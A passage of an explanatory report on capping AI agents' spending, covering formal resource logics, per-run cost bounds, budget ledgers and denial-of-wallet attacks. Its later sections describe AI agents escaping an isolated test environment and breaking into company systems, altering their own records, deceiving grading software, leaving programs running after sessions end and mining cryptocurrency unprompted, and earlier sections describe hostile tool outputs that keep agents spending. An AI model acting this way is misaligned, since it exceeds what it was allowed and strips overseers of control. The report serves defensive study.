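to ask whether the agent can get the report sent for $5 without damaging customer data on the way. A model checker answers by searching a finite model of the situation, which lists the possible states, the actions in each state and what they cost.

*Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) adds actions that produce resources. In its example, two agents trade two resources, which can stand for credits and vouchers. The first agent can trade one voucher for two credits, and the second can then trade one credit for one voucher. Reaching the goal costs five credits.

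The first agent needs three credits and one voucher to start with if it works alone, but the two agents together need only one voucher. The first agent's trade gives them two credits, and the second agent's trade leaves them with one credit and one voucher, so they gain one credit each round. After three rounds and one more trade by the first agent, they have five credits.

The limit b applies at every point in a run, so a group can't overspend and earn the credits back later. It has to trade for the five credits before spending them.

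These questions are much harder to answer when actions can produce resources as well as use them up, because the balance can then grow without limit and there are infinitely many combinations of state and balance. When actions only use up resources, the balance never rises above its starting value, so a program can check every combination.

Alechina and colleagues prove that the problem is still decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches a correct yes or no. When the procedure is searching for a way to reach a goal and returns to a state it has already visited, it compares the resource balances from the two visits. If no resource has increased, the loop was useless and the procedure abandons that path. If one has increased and none has decreased, the procedure treats the increased resource as unlimited from then on, because the agents could repeat the loop as often as they liked.

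The problem is also EXPSPACE-hard, which roughly means that the memory needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It is more manageable when there is only one resource or when resources are never produced. The one-resource case is another reason to convert an agent's tokens and tool fees into money before trying to prove anything about them.

Some closely related logics are undecidable, so no procedure can answer every question in them. Alechina and colleagues attribute the difference between their decidable logic and one of these mainly to their assumption that an agent can always do nothing at no cost. Under that assumption, an agent that has reached its goal can wait forever without exceeding its budget. The assumption fails for an agent that rents a server by the hour, because waiting costs money.

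*Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) gives simpler procedures for models in which every action uses up some of one resource. An operator can create such a resource by giving the agent a fixed number of steps that nothing can renew, so every run ends even if the agent also receives refunds.

### Expected cost and the cost of one run

RB-ATL doesn't use probabilities, so its strategies have to work even in very unlikely cases. A Markov decision process gives the probability of each result of an action. A constrained one also limits cost, and Altman set out the theory in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In the usual form, the planner looks for a strategy that maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost within B:

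maximise E[reward], subject to E[cost] ≤ B

This doesn't cap the cost of any single run. Suppose a data service answers nine requests in ten from a free archive and charges $100 for each of the others. The average cost of a request is

0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $100 = $10

The strategy "make one request" therefore meets an average limit of $10, but it goes $90 over that amount in a tenth of runs.

An average does give some information about large bills. If a cost is never negative, Markov's inequality limits the probability that it reaches an amount a:

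P(cost ≥ a) ≤ E[cost]/a

For a = $100, this gives 10%, exactly the probability in the example. This argument alone can guarantee that the probability of a $100 bill is below 1% only if the average cost is under $1.

Limits on average cost make more sense over many tasks. The total cost of 1,000 independent requests averages $10,000 with a standard deviation of about $950, so a company could plan a monthly budget around it. This doesn't work if the requests aren't independent, for example if the archive goes offline and the service charges for every request that day.

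*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives average costs for agents that check their work and repeat it when it is wrong. Suppose an agent makes k model calls, runs a check that costs as much as c calls, and starts again if any of the k calls went wrong. If each call goes wrong independently with probability ε, the average cost is

(k + c)/(1 − ε)^k

If each attempt takes 10 calls with a 5% error rate, plus a check that counts as one call, a run uses about 18.4 calls on average. About one run in a hundred needs more than five attempts and so uses at least 66 calls. Stopping after five attempts limits every run to 55 calls and lowers the average slightly, to about 18.2, but about 1% of runs then end without an accepted result.

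#### Putting the balance into the state

A planner can guarantee a limit on every run by treating the money already spent as part of the agent's situation. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each state s becomes a pair (s, C), where C is the total cost so far. The agent may take an action with cost c only if

P(C + c ≤ B) = 1

This is the same check a gateway makes using a call's maximum cost, and it also keeps every run within the budget. But the planner also uses the balance to decide what to do, so it can choose a cheaper route early and save money for a step it will need later.

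In the data service example, a $10 limit on every run rules out the request, even though it would be free nine times out of ten. A per-run limit can therefore make an agent give up actions that are good value on average. An operator with thousands of small tasks may prefer to limit the average cost per run over the month, with a looser cap on each run.

Tracking the balance also makes planning slower. A model with 1,000 states and a $5 budget counted in cents has 501 possible balances and up to 501,000 state-balance pairs. A planner can track fewer balances by rounding costs, and the guarantee still holds if it rounds them up. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists results showing that planning under such limits can be computationally hard, along with methods for finding approximate solutions.

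An agent with money left may still be unable to stay within its budget, so *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines which pairs of state and remaining budget are feasible. If a rented server keeps charging after the agent stops, for example, the planner has to refuse the rental unless the budget also covers those later charges.

The same idea works for harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) tracks how many units of damage a system can still take, and once none are left, any unsafe step counts as a failure. *Sauté RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state during training, so one trained strategy can handle different starting budgets.

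### Proofs about language-model agents

All of these planning methods need a model of what each action can do and cost. A language model's choices are hard to analyse this way, but it can be done in small cases. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each state of a decision process to a language model in words and records the action it chooses. The method builds only the states these choices can reach, then passes the result to Storm, a program that calculates exact probabilities.

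Testing an agent's prompts before execution works when the model sees only the current state. An ordinary agent sends the model its whole history every round, so nearly every prompt is new and there are too many to test. Showing the agent its remaining budget also multiplies the number of cases, because the model may choose differently with $2 left than with $3.

Researchers have barely begun to verify probabilistic claims about agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification work, included only one study of probabilistic safety. None of the studies it covered used standard probabilistic model checking tools on an agent's plans. These tools could check a claim like "the probability of spending more than $5 is below 1%", but the result would be only as accurate as the model of the agent's behaviour.

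#### Loops with a fixed number of rounds

The program around the model is easier to analyse. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a formal language for agent programs in which every loop has a maximum number of rounds, n. The loop calls itself with a smaller number each round and stops at zero. The agent therefore finishes within n rounds whatever the model writes, as long as every model and tool call eventually returns.

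Liu then limits the cost to n times the most expensive call, so 20 rounds at $0.01 a call cost at most $0.20. But the proof counts one call per round, while the loop it describes can make a model call and a tool call. Liu's own tests allow for two, which doubles the limit to $0.40. The correct formula is

total cost ≤ n × (m_model + m_tool)

where m_model and m_tool are the most that each kind of call can cost. In one test, a research agent with a limit of 20 rounds made 15 calls out of a possible 40, so a proven limit can be well above typical use.

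Developers don't always set such limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches agent code for loops that can keep making costly calls or adding to stored data with no effective limit. In one example, the open-source project Bisheng calls the model again each time a reply requests a web search, and adds every request to the history. Nothing limits the number of rounds or the time, so the loop ends only when a reply doesn't request a search.

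The tool flagged 74 possible unlimited loops in 6,549 projects, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Most of its warnings were therefore correct, but these results don't show how many loops it missed. The tool also doesn't calculate cost, so a project can pass with a limit of 10,000 rounds.

Limiting an agent's rounds doesn't limit its spending. In Khan's tests with a cap of $0.0054, frameworks that limited only steps or turns exceeded the cap by up to 1,395%.

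#### What a $9 bound assumes

Suppose an agent program makes at most 50 model calls like the one in the reservation example, with up to 20,000 input tokens, an output cap of 8,000 and a maximum cost of $0.18 each. Together they cost at most

50 × $0.18 = $9

The proof holds whatever the model decides to do, as long as its assumptions about the program, the provider and the tools are true. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

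| Assumption | Example of a failure | Possible total |
|---|---|---|
| The program keeps the input within 20,000 tokens | The input starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call | $12.68 |
| The limit of 50 calls includes sub-agents | Each call starts a sub-agent that can make 50 calls of its own | $459 |
| The output cap covers hidden reasoning | The provider bills for 20,000 extra reasoning tokens per call | $24 |
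| Prices stay the same | The provider raises them by 10% | $9.90 |
| Tools are free | Each call leads to a web search that costs $0.01 | $9.50 |
| Every model call goes through the program | The agent finds a key that lets it call the provider directly | No limit |

The developer can enforce the input limit and count sub-agent calls in code that static analysis can check. Tool fees need their own maximum, which the developer can add to the formula. The agent's permissions and network access determine whether it can reach the provider by another route, and the loop's code may not control them.

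The proof does not cover the provider's behaviour, which an operator can only test. Khan tested the input estimate on prompts held out from calibration and found that no estimate was too low, but some reserved almost ten times what was needed. Khan warns that operators have to repeat the calibration for each provider and model. A provider's update can therefore invalidate the $9 bound even if the agent's code stays the same.

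## Preventing retries, restarts and hostile inputs from renewing a budget

The $9 bound covers one run of the program. Restarting the program resets the count of calls to zero, so the agent can spend another $9 without either run exceeding its limit. A budget therefore needs a scope, which determines whose spending counts toward it, and a lifetime, which determines when the count resets.

A gateway stores each counter under an identifier, such as a session number, a task number or an agent's name. If the cap is B and the same work can appear under n identifiers, the real limit is

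total spending ≤ n·B

The cap protects the operator only if something outside the agent keeps n small.

| Event | Why the agent gets a fresh budget | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The cap covers one attempt | Charge every attempt to the task |
| New session | The cap covers one session | Add a cap for each user or month |
| Restart | The counter exists only in memory | Store the counter in a database and reload it |
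| Rename | The gateway trusts the name that the agent supplies | Tie the counter to an identity that the agent can't change |
| Sub-agent | Each sub-agent receives the full cap | Share one counter, or divide the parent's budget |

These events can also combine with a supervisor, a program that restarts any software that stops. Suppose a looping agent uses up a $5 session cap every ten minutes, and the supervisor opens a new session each time. The agent then spends $720 a day, even though every session in the log stays within its cap.

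### How Docker's counters restart

Docker's *Budget* documents the spending limits in the company's agent software. An operator can cap money, tokens or working time. The cap covers a whole session, so sending the agent another message doesn't renew it. Sub-agents share their parent's counter, so a run can't multiply its allowance by starting more of them. Summarising a long history also counts towards the cap.

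A new or restarted session gets a new budget. Docker keeps the counters in memory, so they return to zero when the server restarts or rebuilds the runtime, even if the agent resumes a stored conversation along with the record of its past costs. An agent that had spent $4.90 of its $5 could continue from the same point with another $5, and its long history would make every new call expensive.

To close this gap, the gateway has to save each reservation before it sends the call and reload the total before it allows anything after a restart. Saving the total only at the end of a session wouldn't help, because a crash would end the session before the total was saved.

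Docker is stricter when an agent reaches its limit. It doesn't offer to continue, and somebody has to edit the configuration file to raise the limit. It also records that the run stopped because of its budget, so a supervisor can tell this from a crash and leave the agent stopped. Both protections fail if the agent can edit the configuration file or start new sessions itself.

### Attacks that use up a budget

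Outsiders can also deliberately make an agent waste its budget. In a resource-exhaustion attack, the attacker controls something the agent reads, such as a web page, a tool's output or an error message, and uses it to prolong the agent's work or enlarge its history. When the aim is to run up the victim's bill, security researchers call the attack "denial of wallet".

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks through tool results that stay in the history, so that the agent pays for them again in every later call. A 10,000-token result included in 50 calls to Claude Opus 5.5 costs $2.00 in total without caching and about $0.14 with it. If the tool returns another 10,000 tokens each time, the total cost grows quadratically, as in any long run, but the attacker controls how fast.

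The study tested six attacks. The simplest returns a large block of text with a suggestion to call the tool again. Others change the format each time, send the agent from one tool to another, start small and grow, prompt the model to write at length, or adjust their size to stay under a suspected limit.

In the worst of 243 runs, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. The ratio is high partly because each attack began with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. Dollar costs are easier to interpret. Among the runs with a listed price, the most expensive of 69 attacks cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine normal sessions.

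A less obvious attack can do more damage. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two turns, and the average total input was 22.6 times the input of the first call. The attack that started small reached 385.7 times that amount. Limiting the size of a single result therefore isn't enough, because many modest results can add up to more input than one huge one.

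Deleting old tool results would remove the repeated charge, but the agent may still need them. Zhang and colleagues used each of two providers to run 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When the software deleted those results, agents completed 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider. When it instead used fixed rules to replace each result with a short summary of its facts, they completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. In another version of the 12 tasks, where each result repeated the facts from earlier results, keeping the full results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them.

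Attackers can also exploit loops already in an agent's code. The Bisheng loop that Hou and colleagues found continues as long as the model's replies include web search requests, so a page that keeps suggesting further searches could keep the loop running.

#### OWASP's ranking and Forcepoint's simulation

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, classifies these attacks as "unbounded consumption". SC Media reports that this risk rose from tenth in the 2025 list for language-model applications to sixth in the 2026 list. OWASP (2026) says the new list draws on thousands of real security incidents, but the ranking doesn't show how many of them involved runaway costs.

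The OWASP text, as quoted by SC Media, describes a session whose cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the rise is steady, the whole session costs about $25. No single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit, yet a dozen such sessions cost about $300, so the operator needs a cap that covers all of them together.

SC Media also describes a simulation that the security company Forcepoint published in September 2026. A research agent read a poisoned source that kept listing new subtopics to investigate. The agent made 500 tool calls and spent $10 without limits, compared with one call and $0.02 with them.

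Forcepoint chose these numbers in advance. It stopped the first agent at 500 calls, priced each call at $0.02 and simulated the tool's lookups, so the $10 is not a measurement of what an attack costs. The protected agent had three safeguards (a call budget, a limit on how deeply tasks could nest, and a circuit breaker), so it is impossible to tell which one mattered. That agent probably hadn't finished much research after one call. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen this attack in the real world.

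### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which retries, restarts and new names can't renew an agent's budget during a run. A trusted program called the host manages the task, keeps the accounts and contains the gateway. An attacker can alter tool results, documents and error messages, but not the host's records.

#### One grant for each part of the task

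Before the agent starts, the host loads a fixed graph of the task. Each node is one part of the work, with its own permitted tools and a test for completion. The links between nodes determine their order. The graph for a refund might have three nodes: find the order, check that it qualifies and make the payment. The agent decides how to carry out each node but can't add nodes or change the links.

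The host checks the company's own records to confirm that a node is complete, so an agent or tool can't unlock the next node just by reporting "completed". After each node, the host replaces the conversation with a short summary of verified facts, so text that an attacker planted in one node doesn't carry over to the next.

When a node first becomes available, the host grants it a token budget and permanently records that budget under the node. Every retry or restart then draws on the same budget, whatever name the agent uses.

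To set the size of the grant, the host uses records of normal runs. Suppose a past run made m calls, where call j reserved q_j tokens and used c_j. The smallest starting balance that would have allowed the whole run is

Y = max{c_1 + … + c_m, max_j (c_1 + … + c_(j−1) + q_j)}

For example, two calls that each reserve 10,000 tokens and use 4,000 need a starting balance of 14,000. They use only 8,000 in total, but the second call can't start unless 10,000 tokens remain after the first. From the high end of these values, the host derives a reference amount Ŷ. It then grants

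B_node = 1.02 × max{Ŷ, q_1}

rounded up, where q_1 is the reservation for the node's first call. If the remaining budget can't cover the grant, the host refuses it instead of reducing it.

#### Four stages and one ledger

Every call goes through four stages: reserve, dispatch, settle, and verify and release. The first three follow the reservation procedure described earlier. As in Agent libOS, the gateway doesn't blindly resend a call whose outcome is unclear. In the fourth, the gateway checks the result and any side effects before the agent can read the result. The operator may therefore pay for a result that the agent never receives, but a suspicious result can't trigger more calls.

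The host tracks all tokens in one equation:

H = S + P + A_node + A_ordinary + A_recovery

H is the cap for the whole run, S is settled use, and P is the amount reserved for calls whose token use isn't final. The other three terms are unused tokens: those granted to nodes, those still available for grants, and those in a separate recovery pool. Each operation moves tokens from one term to another, so S can't exceed H if every call stays within its reservation.

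In this example, the cap is 100,000 tokens, with 10% set aside for recovery, and each call can write at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the accounts in thousands of tokens.

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Node | Ordinary | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| The first node gets its grant | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| The gateway reserves 12 for a call | 0 | 12 | 18 | 60 | 10 |
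| The call uses 9 | 9 | 0 | 21 | 60 | 10 |
| A call swollen by hostile text uses 16 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 60 | 10 |
| The node can't afford another call, so recovery reserves 8 | 25 | 8 | 5 | 60 | 2 |
| The recovery call uses 5 and completes the node | 30 | 0 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| The node's unused tokens return | 30 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 5 |

Every row adds up to 100. The interrupted node never uses the 60,000 tokens held for later nodes, even though they would have been more than enough for another call.

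#### A recovery pool that nothing refills

Without a recovery pool, a node that ran out of tokens would end the task. With an unlimited pool, an attacker could keep interrupting the agent to get it more tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore set the pool's size at the start of the run and let all nodes share it. They allow at most three recovery attempts per run, including successful ones.

A recovery attempt can begin after a node exhausts its budget, after the gateway detects a loop or repeated errors, or after a temporary failure such as a timeout. The host first checks what the interrupted calls did. If it can't tell whether a payment went through, it doesn't retry the payment. The host then gives the agent a new conversation containing only verified facts, so recovery calls can be shorter than the ones that failed.

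In the example, a second recovery call of the same size would need 8,000 tokens, but only 5,000 remain, so the gateway would refuse it. The pool has to cover the full output allowance of at least one call. In the experiments, that allowance was about 16,000 tokens for one model and 32,000 for the other. With a pool of 10% of the run's cap, recovery could start only if the cap was above roughly 160,000 tokens for the first model or 320,000 for the second.

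#### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for businesses such as airlines, shops and telephone companies. They used 354 tasks to estimate budgets, 88 to choose settings and 127 for the final test. The comparison agent had the same task graph but no token budgets, recovery pool or completion checks by the host.

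Without an attack, the system made little difference to task completion or token use. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the protected and unprotected agents both completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protected agent completed 86% and the unprotected agent 83%, with nearly equal token use.

The next table shows the strongest version of each attack on Qwen.

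| Attack | Tokens without protection | Tokens with protection | Tasks completed with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four messages of 128 KiB that stay in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 43%, compared with 57% without |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of added text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 percentage points fewer than without |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 48%, compared with 43% without |

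The system saved the most tokens against the oversized tool result. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, with use falling from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000. The system saved few tokens against false errors, because four short errors don't waste many.

These results don't show whether the elaborate design works better than a simple cap, because the comparison agent had no token budget. A limit on the size of tool results alone might have achieved much of the largest saving. The paper also doesn't report the values of H, so readers can't see how close the runs came to the cap.

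No attack in the tests restarted or renamed an agent, so the claim that restarting or renaming can't renew a budget is based on the ledger's design. That design is sound as long as the host stores the ledger's records permanently and recognises the same node each time. In the first attack, the researchers inserted the hostile text as a separate user message, which gives the attacker more power than control of a tool's output would.

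The method for setting grants is also hard to reconcile with the data. The formula for adjusting the reference amount needs at least 19 training tasks at the published settings, but the smallest of the five task groups had only three. The formula also counts a failed training task as needing infinite tokens, so it works only if no more than about 5% of training tasks fail. Yet agents failed about half the banking tasks in the final test. Chen and colleagues may have selected or repeated training runs, but they don't explain how they dealt with this.

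#### Where the design fits

The guarantee assumes that nothing bypasses the gateway, that the host is sound, and that models stay within their output limits. The host must also have the task graph beforehand and be able to check each step against reliable records. Refunds and flight changes meet these conditions. A research agent often can't list its steps until it has read its sources, and no database records whether its report is good enough.

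The cap also applies to only one run. If an agent or attacker can make the host start another run, that run gets a new H. The design keeps n at 1 within a run, but the operator still needs a per-customer or monthly limit to control the number of runs.

### When the attacker uses up the cap

A firm cap limits spending, but an attacker can still use up the budget and stop the work. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the protected Qwen agent completed only 21% to 31% of tasks with recovery switched off, depending on the type of attack. With recovery on, it completed 55% to 64% and used less than 40% of the recovery pool. Per-node budgets without a reserve would therefore have saved tokens but left most tasks unfinished.

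Firm limits can also stop legitimate work when nobody is attacking. Zhang and colleagues built a defence with limits on prompt size, growth, the number of tool calls and cost. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replays at each of three levels of strictness, though recorded attacks can't adapt to the defence. But at the middle level, which allowed five tool turns in a row, it also interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. When the limit on consecutive turns was enforced only if the history was growing abnormally, the defence interrupted none of these workflows and still stopped the recorded attacks. The researchers designed that rule using the same 60 workflows, so it may do less well on new ones.

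A later test used only the cost limit, on 24 other workflows. In one version, the cap stayed at $0.10. In the other, it started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent reached milestones that the host could verify, but the agent's own reports of progress didn't raise it.

| | Fixed cap | Cap that rises with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the cap before completion | 9 | 0 |
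| Average cost | $0.099 | $0.113 |

If the averages cover all 24 workflows, each completed workflow cost about $0.18 under the fixed cap and $0.12 under the rising one, because some of the money spent under the fixed cap went to workflows that never finished. The larger allowance may explain the whole improvement, since the researchers didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16. Tying the increase to progress does limit an attack that only makes the agent loop to the first $0.10, apart from the cost of the last call.

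### Task budgets, reserves and human renewal

Operators can limit this damage in several ways, and each leaves the attacker something.

| Reply | What an attacker can still use up | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A budget for each task | The budget of every task that reads hostile content | Unusually long tasks may run out |
| A reserve for recovery | The ordinary budget, then the reserve if the attack continues | Less money for ordinary work |
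| More money for verified progress | The starting amount, plus any increase the agent earns | Somebody has to define milestones that software can check |
| Human renewal | Every top-up that a person approves | The work waits for an answer |

Budgets for each task should come first, because they keep one hostile page from stopping everybody's work. If a company's agents share $200 a day with no smaller limits, a single looping agent can spend it all. With a $5 cap per task, an attacker has to disrupt 40 tasks to use up the shared budget. On a public service, the attacker may be able to submit those 40 tasks, so the company also needs a cap for each customer. If anyone can open a new account in a minute, an attacker can get a fresh budget by opening another account, just as an agent can by changing its name when the budget is tied to a name it controls.

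A reserve helps when the agent can continue without the hostile content. It does little if the agent reads the same page again, so Chen and colleagues give the agent a fresh conversation. Ordinary work must also be unable to spend the reserve, or the attack will use it up before recovery begins.

Having a person renew the budget suits valuable tasks that software can't judge, such as a research report. If each approval adds a fixed amount a, the limit after k approvals is B + k·a. The request should show what the agent has finished and spent since the last approval, because a reviewer can't tell a hard task from an attack by the total alone. An attacker who causes many requests can wear reviewers down until they approve without looking.

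Who can raise a limit matters as much as the limit itself. Zhang and colleagues propose letting providers, companies and users each set a limit, with the tightest taking precedence. A user could lower the company's limit for a task but couldn't raise it. They place enforcement in the host, since a tool only supplies text and a provider only counts tokens. Companies also have to decide who watches for attacks of this kind. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, told SC Media that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how agents work.

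## Limits on what a budget can do against a persistent agent

An agent that can't renew its budget may still get what it needs from sources the budget doesn't cover. The risk is greatest with a persistent agent, one that keeps pursuing a goal after refusals and across sessions.

A persistent agent changes its approach when a step fails, whereas a looping agent wastes money by repeating the step. A spending cap is enough to deal with looping. But if the gateway refuses a paid search, a persistent agent might look for a free source, save its notes for the next session or ask another agent for help.

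Persistence is also different from hostility, since a persistent agent may cause harm unintentionally while working on an ordinary task. Operators usually want some persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first error can't finish a long job.

### Two documented cases

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had budgets of different sizes and that many ran for several days.

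About 1,200 agents exchanged messages that OpenAI had not meant to allow, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their budgets don't appear to have ended the attack. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process shut them down, because it found no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out at once. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

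METR used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and may have described other agents too charitably, so its accounts of individual agents are less reliable than its overall account.

The attack looks like persistence rather than hostility. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass their tests, many of which may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 test tasks have never been solved by any model. These are 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents soon found answers they could have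 submitted, but they kept working for days because they expected a check on how they had obtained those answers. METR found that OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

Smaller budgets might have helped. OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning and found that those allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the exchange of messages. But it ran the tests without its products' safeguards. In later preliminary tests, adding the products' standard instructions and software could cut the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore better evidence of what persistent agents can do than of how often deployed agents will do it.

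In the second case, ROME, an agent from an Alibaba-affiliated team, tried to use training computers to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The team mentions no budget for the agent's computing time in its account of the episode. The first warning came from a network firewall, not the training statistics.

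### The argument in five premises

The case that a budget can contain such an agent rests on five premises:

1. Every resource the agent uses passes through a meter.
2. The agent can't alter the counter or the limit.
3. All the agent's identities draw on one account.
4. The allowance renews only a limited number of times.
5. Each unit of the resource can do only a limited amount of harm.

Let B be the budget, k the number of renewals and κ the most harm that one unit can do. Then

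harm ≤ κ·(k + 1)·B

Under the first three premises, the agent uses at most (k + 1)·B in total. The fourth makes this limit finite, and the fifth converts it into a limit on harm. With a $5 budget (B), two renewals (k) and at most $20 of damage for each dollar spent, the agent can do at most $300 of damage.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the agent's aims or abilities, so if the premises are true, the limit holds even for a hostile agent. But a more capable agent has more ways to make the first three premises false.

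### Resources outside the meter

If the agent gets x units from a source the operator doesn't meter, the limit becomes κ·((k + 1)·B + x), and nothing in the operator's accounts limits x. A server that costs somebody else $2 an hour provides $336 of computing in a week, more than 22 times the $15 that the operator authorised in the example above.

In July, AI agents stored files in another service's user account and ran programs in a computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. Some also left behind programs that sent information after the agents had finished. A budget that ends with the agent's last model call doesn't cover these programs.

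An operator can respond by putting the agent on a network that reaches only the gateway. But then the network contains the agent, and the budget only governs what the agent does inside it. OpenAI's tests had this kind of isolation, and it failed. Kaptein and colleagues assume, but cannot prove, that an agent's surroundings allow all of its actions to be intercepted. For high-risk uses, they advise operators to limit an agent's ability to run code or to confine the code to an environment the operator controls.

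Even a complete meter shows only how much of a resource an agent used, not what the agent used it for. ROME's mining used processors that the team had assigned to training. A cap on processor time would have limited the waste, but the meter would have counted an hour of mining the same as an hour of training.

### Altering or disabling the counter

In the July incident, many agents looked for ways to alter their own records. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or runs, but they are hard to reconcile.

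A budget counter can avoid being misled by false reports if it doesn't rely on data from the agent's machine. A model provider counts tokens on its own computers as it generates them, so a false entry in a transcript doesn't change the count. Measurements of tool use are less secure if the machine that runs the agent's code also measures its own processor time. In that case, the operator should take the measurement from the software that hosts the machine.

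An agent could also disable a meter by overloading it, without changing any numbers. On 4 July, sustained heavy traffic from agents made a shared software service at OpenAI unavailable. If this happened to a gateway, the operator would have to choose between stopping all agents and letting them continue without a budget. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them the only acceptable default where regulations require a guarantee. With that default, one busy agent could halt everyone's work, so each agent also needs its own rate limit, applied before its requests reach the gateway.

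### Work that passes between agents

The third premise can fail even if no agent can rename itself or open a second account. METR describes an agent that met another with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent sent the second its notes, and the second went on to coordinate work by hundreds of others. The first agent's goal continued on the second agent's budget, and neither agent had to exceed its own.

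Counting both agents' usage against one task's budget would close this gap. Bounded Autonomy similarly ties its grants to parts of a task instead of to agents. This would not have been enough in July, because most of the agents had different tasks and a common interest in deceiving the software grading them.

The operator can add a cap over the whole experiment, but it has to be large enough for all the legitimate work. Suppose 20,000 agents have $5 each, for a total cap of $100,000. The combined budgets of 700 attackers come to $3,500, or 3.5% of the cap, so they could spend everything they have without coming near it. (OpenAI withheld the real budgets.)

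Some agents also became useful to the group because they were running low on budget. Coordinators had other agents find them and push them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. An agent near its limit loses almost nothing by agreeing, because it has little chance of succeeding anyway. The remaining budget wasn't the only factor, since METR also describes an agent that agreed to take part while it still had a very large budget, after concluding that its chances were already close to zero. A wind-down rule would help by blocking such experiments.

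### Patience and renewing allowances

A renewing allowance works like a rate limit, so a patient agent can simply wait for more. Suppose a harmful project takes W actions, and the agent can take b actions at once and r more each hour. The project then takes

T = (W − b)/r

hours. With W = 1,000, b = 20 and r = 10, that is 98 hours, or about four days. Halving r to 5 raises it to 196 hours, just over eight days. The agent finishes under either limit unless somebody stops it first.

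Slow work requires the agent to carry its progress from one period to the next, but clearing its memory may not be enough to stop it. OpenAI did something close to this on 6 July, when it replaced the shared service that earlier agents had used to exchange messages, erasing what they had written. In METR's data, the next group of agents started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages again within 20 hours. OpenAI points out that it had trained the model while agents were already communicating in this way. The habit may therefore have survived in the model itself, in which case deleting files would not remove it.

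Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes agents don't study the limits to plan how to stay under them. In March 2026, they called this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. Four months later, OpenAI's agents were studying how software would grade their work and planning around it. Grading software is a different control from a budget, but this behavior makes the assumption hard to defend for budgets too.

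They suggest simulating how a path might continue before allowing the next step, so that a policy could catch a series of small, permitted actions that leads to a forbidden result. They leave open whether a gateway can do this reliably without relying on another unpredictable model.

Patience does not help an agent get around a budget that never renews, provided that the other premises hold. Such a budget suits a task with an end, such as writing a report. A customer-service agent that works all year needs new money every month, so its operator must rely on somebody noticing when something goes wrong.

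### Harm before anyone stops the agent

The value of noticing quickly is easy to calculate. Let h be the most harm that one action can do and D the time until somebody stops the agent. By the token-bucket bound, the agent can take at most b + rD actions in that time, so

harm ≤ h(b + rD)

Suppose an agent starts with 20 actions, gains 10 more an hour and runs for six hours before somebody stops it. It can take at most 20 + 10 × 6 = 80 actions. The table gives the limit for longer delays.

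| Time until somebody stops the agent | Most actions | Most harm at $50 per action |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 80 | $4,000 |
| 1 day | 260 | $13,000 |
| 11 days | 2,660 | $133,000 |

The longest delay was in the July incident, when agents reached the internet on 8 July and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. To hold an agent to 80 actions over 11 days, the operator would have to allow only one new action every 4.4 hours, which would make most agents useless. Faster detection is therefore more useful than an extremely tight rate limit.

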